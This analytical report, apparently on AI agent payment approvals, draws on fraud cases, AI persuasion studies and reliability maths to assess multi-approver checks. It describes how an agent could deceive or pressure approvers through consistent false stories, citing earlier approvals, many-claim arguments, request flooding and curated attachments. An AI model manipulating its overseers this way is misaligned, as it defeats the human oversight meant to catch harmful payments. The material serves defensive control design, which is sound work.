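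Continuing to question an insider could also be unpleasant. Rusnak berated the back office and, according to some documents from the time, threatened to have its employees fired. When its staff finally challenged his confirmations, his manager warned that losing Rusnak's profits would force job cuts in their department. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, and the teams who examined him were relatively inexperienced. He also told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him, so each examination that missed the fraud made the next person's doubts seem less reasonable.

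Kerviel fits this last part of the pattern less well because he was neither senior nor famous, although he reported 59% of his desk's trading profits in 2007. The middle office was short of staff that year while the volume of trades doubled, which may have discouraged long inquiries as effectively as bullying did at Allfirst.

### What three failures can prove

Official inquiries follow disasters, so, like ACFE's survey, they leave out the frauds that a control stopped early. The three cases therefore can't show how often one person satisfies many checkers, or how often another checker would have helped.

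Bad luck could even produce a record like Kerviel's. Suppose each of the 38 missed alerts with a direct link to the fraud had an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of exposing him. All 38 would fail about 2% of the time. With enough frauds in the world, a few would survive that many alerts, and those would be the ones that caused huge losses and led to inquiries.

But the alerts failed in similar ways, which luck doesn't explain. The inspectors gave nearly the same reason for department after department: staff followed the procedure and did not verify what Kerviel told them. This points to a shared weakness, and adding another department with the same kind of procedure would not have removed it.

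The inspectors also had hindsight. Staff in 2007 saw these anomalies among many that really were mistakes, and none of the three inquiries counted those mistakes. Société Générale examined 315 other employees whose trading or circumstances raised questions, and found that none had used Kerviel's methods. That is some evidence that frauds like his were rare there, but the search would have missed other kinds of fraud.

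Kotz found that numerous private firms saw the same warning signs about Madoff as the SEC and, without any legal power to demand information, decided that investing with him was unwise. The firms could decline to invest on suspicion alone, whereas the SEC needed evidence of wrongdoing. Perhaps people check better when they can refuse without proving anything. However, many others did invest, and Kotz did not compare the numbers in his testimony.

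Kerviel could keep trading while accountants puzzled over his answers, but a payment that needs three signatures stays blocked while any approver has doubts. The cases may therefore exaggerate the danger to a company that requires approval beforehand. The company would lose this advantage if its approvers felt they had to justify a refusal.

The three cases show that one person can satisfy many separate checkers, most of them apparently honest, over several years. Approval by several people therefore does not guarantee that a request is safe. However, designers cannot use these cases to estimate how often a new arrangement would fail.

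### How an AI agent would differ

Société Générale's inspectors thought that managing the fictitious trades was probably a major burden for Kerviel on top of his real job. An AI agent could keep its story consistent with much less effort. That would help it most against careful approvers, since less careful ones may accept a contradictory story. The SEC's staff noticed Madoff's contradictions and accepted his explanations anyway.

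All three men knew they were lying, but an agent may be mistaken. Approvers who looked for evasiveness or a motive would then find neither, and might become more confident because they had all received the same wrong answer.

Although an agent cannot threaten to resign, or go to church with the treasurer as Rusnak did, a company may depend on it, and an approver who stops it could hold up hundreds of other payments. The manager who introduced the agent might also defend it as Rusnak's manager defended him, by blaming each problem on the people asking questions. An agent could tell the treasury employee that purchasing and accounts payable have already approved, just as Madoff cited his past examinations.

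The French inspectors had to piece together Kerviel's 74 alerts after the loss, and Allfirst did not record Rusnak's phone calls. A company that keeps its agent's messages could automatically list every question approvers ask the agent, with the answer and whether anyone verified it. Suppose one approver asks why a supplier's letter has no date, another why the supplier changed banks, and a third why its phone number is new. Each question may have a harmless answer, but an approver who saw all three would have good reason to wait before approving. The list would miss doubts that approvers never raised with the agent, and somebody would have to read the list.

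Rusnak walked out of the building when the back office challenged his confirmations, and Madoff eventually confessed. A company shouldn't count on an agent to give itself away like that. But neither Kerviel nor Rusnak could explain away what his bank learned by calling the firm on the other side of a supposed trade. Phoning a supplier on a number the agent did not provide should work for the same reason, if the approver acts on the reply.

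## Estimating how far an AI agent can sway its approvers

Phoning a supplier protects a company only if the approver makes the call and acts on the answer. An AI agent might talk the approver out of either. Researchers have recently measured how much AI can change people's opinions, choices and spending, mostly in conversations about politics, shopping or data analysis. Their results need some adjustment before they apply to a payments team.

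### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI persuasion with that of skilled humans. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

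| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

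All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No human persuader was reliably better than the AI average.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points and, in the same analysis, the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. The 6.0 figure is higher than the one in the table because this analysis estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

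The effect on people who initially disagreed is more relevant to approval design than the average effect. Among participants who first opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment tested actions as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. The money was real, but participants could lose no more than the bonus they had just received.

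When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading gives a payments team little protection, since an approver only has to stay persuaded until they click "approve".

### Restricting what the agent may say

The gap between AI and the best humans closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages. The limit cut the models' messages from 294 words to 55 and raised their response time from under a second to 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

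The likely reason is that the limited models had room for fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. This correlation between group averages doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion, but the limit also had its largest effects on how strong participants found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

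Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. An approver who hears 37 reasons for a payment may be more convinced than one who hears 12, even if many of the extra reasons are wrong.

This suggests an easy control, restricting how much the agent may tell approvers. The company in the earlier example could replace free conversation with a form that shows the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, how the change request arrived and where to find the original documents. The agent could answer each question in at most 50 words, and only a human could reopen a refused request.

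Coached champion debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, which implies that the unrestricted AI moved them by about 13.8 points and the restricted AI by about 9.6. The limit therefore removed only about 30% of the AI's effect and left it about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

A stricter limit might do more. Persuasion in these experiments rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. A line through the two AI results gives:

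- effect ≈ 9.6 + 3.7 × ln(*claims* ÷ 12)

Each halving of the number of claims would then remove about 2.6 points, so an agent limited to three claims would have an effect of about 4.4 points. This estimate is extrapolated from two results about political opinions, and nobody has tested it on approvals.

The company's software would have to enforce the limit, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed instructions about message length only loosely. They had to adjust the instructions every day to get the right average length. The limit should also cover the whole exchange, including attachments, because an agent could otherwise spread 37 claims over a dozen short messages. Slowing the agent down is less certain to help, because the experiment changed length and speed together, and an approver working through a queue may not notice a 92-second delay.

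If an agent's messages must be short, it may leave out facts that count against its request, so the form should have compulsory fields for anything that failed to match. A more serious weakness is that some deceptions are short. A forged letter with a new account number needs no argument, and Kerviel and Rusnak satisfied many of their checkers with brief explanations. Limiting messages therefore protects approvers mainly from argument and pressure, and does little about false facts.

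### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Participants in those experiments were members of the public with no particular knowledge of the issues. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Each analyst spent about an hour using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advice service for its members.

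The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of cost. Another was whether to compare farms before and after they joined, or members with non-members, adjusting for their differences. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that it had been assigned a side.

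The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to pick a given option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

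Many of the analysts may have had no view to change. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent usually gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and that on 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when an analyst had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that this was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

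The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference between expanding and ending the service shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence (p = 0.069). However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this calculation, so it deserves less weight than the 86%.

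An agent may largely settle a decision through small choices it makes before anyone discusses it. For example, a payments agent decides whether a slightly different company name is a typing error, or whether an email counts as confirmation. Each choice may be reasonable, and the approver then sees a request that has passed every check.

Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers choosing whichever analysis gives the most impressive result. Such a choice is unlikely to have produced a 72-point difference, so the late registration is mainly a reason for caution about the borderline results.

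Analysts who used the agent also did better work than the few who did not. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious errors, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without the agent, so 55% means six analysts. All 11 had chosen to work without AI, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and they may have differed from the others in skill or experience. The comparison therefore can't show how many errors the agent prevented, but it is a reason not to assume that a company would make better decisions by keeping AI away from its staff.

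Both options in the trial were defensible, so it doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes by following the agent. Their role was also like that of someone preparing work with the agent, whereas an approver sees the work when it is finished. An approver has had less time to absorb the agent's reasoning, but also knows less about the choices behind the work.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested bad advice in an experiment published in September 2026. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each problem had one best option and three worse ones. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instruction plus established influence tactics.

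Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the two dishonest advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. If 20% of people would otherwise have preferred it (an invented figure), multiplying the odds by five would raise that to 56%. In the financial problems, 87% and 79% of participants still called the dishonest advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Asking approvers whether they are happy with an agent would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it is misleading them.

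An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2024 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an AI system told 1,192 people whether news headlines were true. Its wrong answers misled people more when they came with a deceptive explanation than when they came alone. Explanations that did not logically support the answer were less convincing. This is some reason for approvers to ask a payments agent for the documents behind a request without its commentary.

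*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on how such influence works. The experiments used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The paper distinguishes manipulation, which bypasses a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons that the person can examine.

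Participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Some versions of the model had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards slanted the same way, which helps separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of one-sided information. After the discussion, participants could commit to an action or put money behind their view.

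The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied between subjects and countries. A figure from an experiment on British politics may therefore not apply to invoice approvals, or to an office in another country. Akbulut and colleagues also found that models that used manipulative techniques more often were not consistently more successful. So even if a company scans its agent's messages for flattery or false urgency and finds none, the agent may still have swayed the approvers.

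### Whether expertise, labels or warnings help

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about a political issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear but small.

IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The analysts were also experts in statistics but new to farming, so they lacked the kind of knowledge that comes from long experience in a job. A treasury employee who has dealt with a supplier for ten years, for example, may remember that it has never changed its bank.

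Older research gives some reason for pessimism. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it. In a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid, though six people are too few to say much about experts in general.

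Expertise seems to help most when it leads people to check more. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less as a result. A company that judges approvers by how many requests they clear would discourage the checking that makes experts useful.

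Telling people that a message comes from an AI has little effect on how much it persuades them. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University, about 1,600 Americans read policy arguments labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds. Labels would add even less in an approval system, where everyone already knows that the requests come from an AI agent, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

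A warning might work better if it were specific. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had been given a side, and a general reminder that AI can make mistakes would not have alerted them to this. Approvers could act on a notice that the agent has presented only the case for approval, or that nobody has confirmed the new account by phone. The experiments described here did not test such warnings.

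Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. A company could adapt the second idea by having approvers record a provisional decision based on the original documents before they see the agent's summary. Given the 60% switching rate, many would probably still change their minds. But the company would have a record of these changes, and could ask for another review whenever a provisional refusal became an approval.

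### Approval fatigue

An approver tired of routine requests may not read the agent's arguments. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission to run commands or change files. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal, since careful users might also approve 93% if nearly all were harmless.

Laboratory studies measure the problem better because the researchers know the right answers. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Bad requests probably make up less than 1% of what a payments team receives, although reading a request is a different task from searching a picture.

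Some of these misses may be slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group later found that rare targets remained hard to spot in more complicated searches, even when people could correct themselves. Letting any approver change their mind during a short delay between the last approval and the payment would at least catch the slips.

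Repetition seems to be a particular problem. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept an automatic reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and that repeated reminders reduced acceptance further. However, clinicians did not become less likely to accept a newly introduced reminder over time. If approvers are similar, the number of requests they face at once may matter more than how long they have been doing the job.

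This is a reason to limit an agent's requests as well as its messages. An agent that can resubmit a refused request, or send 40 requests late on a Friday, has some control over how carefully people read them. The company could cap the number of requests each approver receives in a day, release them in an order the agent does not choose, and show earlier refusals next to any new attempt. Adding approvers also adds work. If 100 requests a day need three approvals each instead of one, staff must do 300 reviews instead of 100, and each review may get less attention.

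### Applying the results to an approver with a duty to refuse

None of these experiments tested whether an agent could persuade professionals it worked with to approve a harmful request they had a duty to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues studied members of the public, whose only reason to resist a political argument was their own opinions. Anthropic's analysts were professionals, but they chose between two harmless options. Sabour's participants had a wrong answer to avoid, but no professional duty to avoid it.

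Real approvers could be harder to sway. They might lose their jobs over a bad payment, they know the company's rules, and they can ask a colleague before deciding. Refusing is also easier than winning an argument, because an approver can accept every point the agent makes and still insist on a phone call before approving.

On the other hand, most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, whereas a payments agent may have spent months earning its approvers' trust with correct requests. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations increase AI's influence. The humans and AI models in their experiments also argued about public issues that participants could have read about elsewhere, but an approver may know only what the agent has told them about a supplier's new bank. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2026, so a company may already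 be using a more persuasive one.

The published percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often an approver would wrongly consent. Neither an 86% rate of following an agent when choosing between two reasonable options nor a 13-point change of opinion measures the share of harmful requests that would get through. But the experiments make it unsafe to assume that the chance of wrongful consent is close to zero just because an approver is experienced or knows that the agent is an AI. A designer should try a range of values for that chance, higher for approvers who read only the agent's summary and lower for those who have time to check the facts elsewhere.

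## Calculating what each extra approver adds

Suppose each of the company's three approvers would consent to 10% of the harmful requests they see, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A harmful request gets through only if all three approve it. The chance of this depends heavily on whether they tend to be wrong about the same requests.

### If the approvers fail independently

Let *q* be the chance that one approver wrongly consents. Approvers fail independently if one person's mistake makes a mistake by the next no more likely. Their chances then multiply:

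- two approvers: *q*² = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
- three approvers: *q*³ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

The same multiplication works when approvers have different chances of being fooled. If a treasury employee has a 2% chance and two colleagues each have a 30% chance, all three would be fooled 0.18% of the time.

On these figures, each new approver with a 10% failure rate removes 90% of the remaining risk, provided that approvers fail independently. Independence is hard to achieve, even where rules demand it. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with such rules over 90% of the time but checked only 1% of the doses independently. The study found no significant association between compulsory double checks and medication errors.

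### Adding a correlation

The beta-binomial model allows for some harmful requests being more convincing than others. In this model, *V* is the chance that an approver consents to a given harmful request. It might be 1% for a badly forged letter and 90% for an excellent one. The model draws a new *V* for each request, and each approver then consents with probability *V*, independently of the others.

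Two numbers describe the model. One is *q*, which is now the average of *V* over all harmful requests. The other is *ρ* (rho), the correlation between any two approvers' failures. At *ρ* = 0 they fail independently, and at *ρ* = 1 they always fail together. (Statistics software usually asks for α = *q*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and β = (1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* instead.) If *k* approvers have already failed, the chance that the next one also fails is:

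- [*q*(1 − *ρ*) + *kρ*] ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With *q* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.3, the first approver fails 10% of the time. If the first has failed, the second fails 37% of the time, and if both have failed, the third fails 51.5% of the time. The chance rises because each failure is a sign that the request is a convincing one. Multiplying these figures gives:

- two fail together: 10% × 37% = 3.7%
- three fail together: 10% × 37% × 51.5% = 1.9%

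The three approvers are therefore 19 times as likely to all fail as three independent approvers would be. They protect the company about as well as 1.7 independent approvers would.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, because no one has measured it for AI agents and the people who approve their requests. All three approvers would fail 0.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.1, and 3.9% of the time at 0.5. A company could estimate its own correlation by planting known bad requests among the real ones.

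*Tool and Trainer* (2025) provides the nearest measurement, from an experiment in which people diagnosed cancer with or without help from a predictive AI. Those without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. A majority vote raised this to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent. The 75.6% matches the expected result for three people answering a yes-or-no question. If that was the set-up, the shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.3 in the beta-binomial model. People's errors may therefore be this correlated even when nobody is trying to persuade them, because some cases are hard for everybody.

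AI help during the task made participants' errors less alike. However, that AI was meant to predict the right diagnosis, whereas a payments agent may give every approver the same argument for saying yes. There is a similar gap in the evidence on academic reviewing, where *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of whether AI assistance narrows the range of reviewers' opinions and warns that this could happen even with humans still involved.

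### When one mistake can fool everyone

Two models with the same *q* and *ρ* can still disagree about a third approver. Suppose that for 30% of harmful requests all three approvers rely entirely on the agent's summary, and so either all fail or all succeed. For the other 70% they check separately. The correlation between any two of them is still 0.3, but the chance that *n* approvers all fail is now:

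- *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)*q*ⁿ

For three approvers this gives 3.1% instead of 1.9%. The difference grows as the company adds people:

| Approvers who must all consent | Independent | Beta-binomial, *ρ* = 0.3 | Shared reliance, *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

In the beta-binomial model, the third approver removes 1.8 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.9 for an independent third approver, because the first two correlated approvers leave more risk to remove. With shared reliance, a fourth or fifth approver is nearly useless, because the remaining 3% risk comes almost entirely from requests that would fool anyone who relied on the same summary.

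A company considering a fourth approver should therefore ask what that person could notice that the other three could not. If there is nothing, the company would do better to give one of the existing approvers a separate source of evidence.

### The nuclear industry's method

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have long had to estimate how often a checker will miss an operator's mistake. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft of the handbook they completed in 1983, Swain and Guttmann (1980) proposed a method that needs less mathematics. An analyst judges how strongly one error depends on the previous one and chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with its own formula.

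Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one. (THERP is the name of the handbook's method.) If *a* is the degree of dependence, the chance of failing after the previous person has failed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. With *q* = 10%, the levels give:

| Dependence | *a* | Handbook formula | Next approver fails after a failure | All three fail |
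|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *q* | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*q*)/20 | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*q*)/7 | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *q*)/2 | 55% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

For two approvers, *a* is equivalent to *ρ* in the beta-binomial model, so a correlation of 0.3 lies between moderate and high dependence. The methods differ for the third approver. As a simplification, Swain and Guttmann count only the immediately preceding failure, so the third approver is no more likely to fail after two failures than the second is after one.

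They advise analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time or place, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them are similar in status, training and responsibility. If two levels of dependence seem equally suitable, the analyst should pick the higher one. A very low estimated chance of joint failure is a reason to recheck the assumptions. The company's approvers work in different departments, which counts towards a lower level. But if they all read the same summary on the same afternoon, high dependence seems a reasonable starting point.

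The level of dependence also varies with the kind of mistake. In Swain and Guttmann's example, a taxpayer gives a firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm cannot catch this, so dependence is complete. But if the taxpayer and the firm each prepare a return from those records, their arithmetic errors are independent. Similarly, three approvers may be good at catching a misplaced decimal point but unable to detect a forged letter, so a designer should use a separate correlation for each.

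Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on SPAR-H, a method adapted from the handbook, puts less weight on time and place by themselves. It attributes dependence to a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. People who diagnose a problem from the same instrument readings are likely to err together, but new information from any source can break this dependence.

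SPAR-H also says that, in a series of checkers, the second should have at least moderate dependence and the third at least high. At these minimum levels, the chance that all three approvers fail would be 10% × 22.9% × 55% = 1.3%. NRC limits the rule to people who check an operator's work over the operator's shoulder, and considers independence more likely between larger, separate tasks. The 1.3% therefore assumes that the approvers' checking is similar to over-the-shoulder checking.

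None of these levels has much evidence behind it. Yang and Park say that the handbook's values never had a documented technical basis. They studied student operators starting up a simulated reactor and estimated the degree of dependence at 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the eight include only pairs with a joint failure, which pushes the figures up. The same student also performed both actions in a pair. The results suggest that strong dependence is possible, but they can't provide a figure for three people in different departments.

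### Repeated attempts

A small chance of joint failure can become a large one if the agent makes many harmful requests. If *J* is the chance of a joint failure on one request, the chance of at least one in *m* requests is:

- 1 − (1 − *J*)ᵐ

Over 20 requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 2% if *J* is 0.1% and about 32% if *J* is 1.9%. To have an even chance of getting one through, the agent would need 693 requests with independent approvers and 36 with the correlated approvers.

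This formula assumes that each request has its own *V*, drawn independently of earlier requests. Twenty unrelated mistakes by a careless agent might come close to meeting that assumption. If the agent sends the same forged letter 20 times and the approvers react identically each time, the chance stays at 1.9%. The chance could exceed 32% if the agent learns from each refusal which argument to drop.

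The formula also assumes that the company carries on as before after refusing a harmful request. Suppose instead that each refusal leads the company to shut the agent down with probability *s*. Even if the agent could otherwise try forever, its chance of ever succeeding would be:

- *J* ÷ [*J* + *s*(1 − *J*)]

If *J* is 1.9% and *s* is 20%, this comes to about 9%. Investigating one refusal in five, and stopping the agent each time, would therefore protect the company better than allowing 20 attempts with no consequences. This works only if someone recognises the refused request as harmful rather than as a routine error.

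### Why agreement may prove little

A manager might find it reassuring that two reviewers reached the same conclusion. But suppose each of them follows the same agent's preference 86% of the time, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. They agree when both follow the agent or when both reject its choice:

- 0.86² + 0.14² = 76%

The two reviewers would agree this often whatever the merits of the request, compared with 50% of the time if each flipped a coin. When the reviewers agree, they have picked the agent's option 97% of the time, so their agreement is mainly evidence of what the agent wanted.

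The correlation between their choices would be about 0.52 if the agent was equally likely to favour either option. That is well above the 0.3 used in the earlier calculations, although both options in Anthropic's trial were reasonable.

Agreement is much more informative when reviewers are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how likely a majority is to be right. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, and the majority is ahead by *d* votes, the answer is:

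- 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ]

If three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, assuming both answers were equally likely to begin with. If all three repeat a single source that is right 70% of the time, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree.

People can mistake the second situation for the first. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) models a worker who counts the same evidence twice, once from their own observation and once from an AI's recommendation. A more capable AI can then make the worker less accurate. An approver who sees two earlier approvals could make the same mistake if all three had read the same summary. However, in the data Bennouna analysed, workers gave an AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

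### Voting rules and wrongful refusals

Requiring all three approvers to consent also blocks some sound requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of them, independently of the others, the share that the company blocks is:

- 1 − 0.95³ = 14%

A company could reduce this by accepting any two approvals out of three. If *J₂* is the chance that two particular approvers both fail and *J₃* the chance that all three do, then a harmful request gets through with probability 3*J₂* − 2*J₃*. Independent approvers would let through 2.8% of harmful requests under this rule, and correlated ones 7.3%. The table applies the beta-binomial model with *ρ* = 0.3 to both kinds of mistake:

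| Rule | Harmful requests approved: independent / correlated | Sound requests blocked: independent / correlated |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% / 10% | 5% / 5% |
| Both of two | 1% / 3.7% | 9.8% / 8.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% / 7.3% | 0.7% / 3.4% |
| All three | 0.1% / 1.9% | 14.3% / 10.8% |

With correlated approvers, the two-of-three rule is only slightly safer than a single approver, and it lets the agent ignore whichever approver is hardest to persuade. However, it blocks far fewer sound requests. Correlation slightly helps the rule that requires all three approvals, because the approvers then more often wrongly refuse the same requests.

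A bigger panel would not fix majority voting. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of enough independent voters, each right more than half the time, is almost certain to be right. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows that this guarantee fails under the beta-binomial model. However many people vote, the majority still goes wrong on any request for which *V* is above one half. With *q* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.3, this happens for about 4.5% of harmful requests.

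The value of a third approver depends on the size of the payment. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the company $200,000, that blocking a sound request costs $50 in delay, and that each review costs $3. Moving from two correlated approvers to three would save about $3,600 in expected fraud losses per 1,000 requests. It would also add about $1,200 in delays and $3,000 in reviews, so the company would lose money overall. If the harmful request would cost $1 million, the same change would save about $18,000 at the same added cost. These prices are invented, and a company would need to use its own.

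## Giving approvers evidence the agent does not control

In the shared-reliance model, three approvers would all wrongly consent to about 3.1% of harmful requests, and adding a fourth would hardly lower that rate. Giving one of the three a separate source of evidence would lower it much more. The other two would both wrongly consent to the same request 3.7% of the time. If the third still errs 10% of the time, but independently of them, all three would wrongly consent to 3.7% × 10%, or about 0.4%, of harmful requests.

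An independent channel gives an approver evidence without letting the agent write, select or alter it. Selection matters because an agent that cannot edit emails can still mislead an approver by choosing which ones to attach.

The company has to keep the agent away from the source of the facts, the screen that displays the request, and the approver's conversations with other people. Protecting only one is not enough. An approver who phones the supplier to check an account number, then clicks "approve" on a page the agent can rewrite, may approve a different number.

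### Where the facts come from

Auditors have long checked cash independently by writing to the bank. This check failed at Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, fooled auditors and regulators for 20 years with fictitious bank statements and confirmations, according to Elder, Janvrin and Caster in *Peregine*. About $215 million of customers' money was missing when the firm collapsed in July 2012.

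The outside auditor sent a letter asking for the bank balance, but let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and name the recipient, according to an announcement by the US futures regulator (CFTC, 2013). The letter went to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own regulator, made a similar mistake by mailing its requests to a box number it had found on a forged bank letter. Its president explained this to the US Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (Roth, 2012), adding that real banks often use such boxes too.

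In 2011 the real bank confirmed a balance of $7 million, according to RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a trading firm's summary of an inquiry that NFA commissioned. The NFA supervisor did not compare this with Peregrine's figures. The junior auditor accepted a "corrected copy" without question and assumed that the supervisor would handle the matter. An earlier *PFGBest Update* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on one unnamed source, that the correction came by fax a few days later and showed more than $200 million. As with the SEC's replies about Madoff's unchecked trades, people received the evidence but did not act on it.

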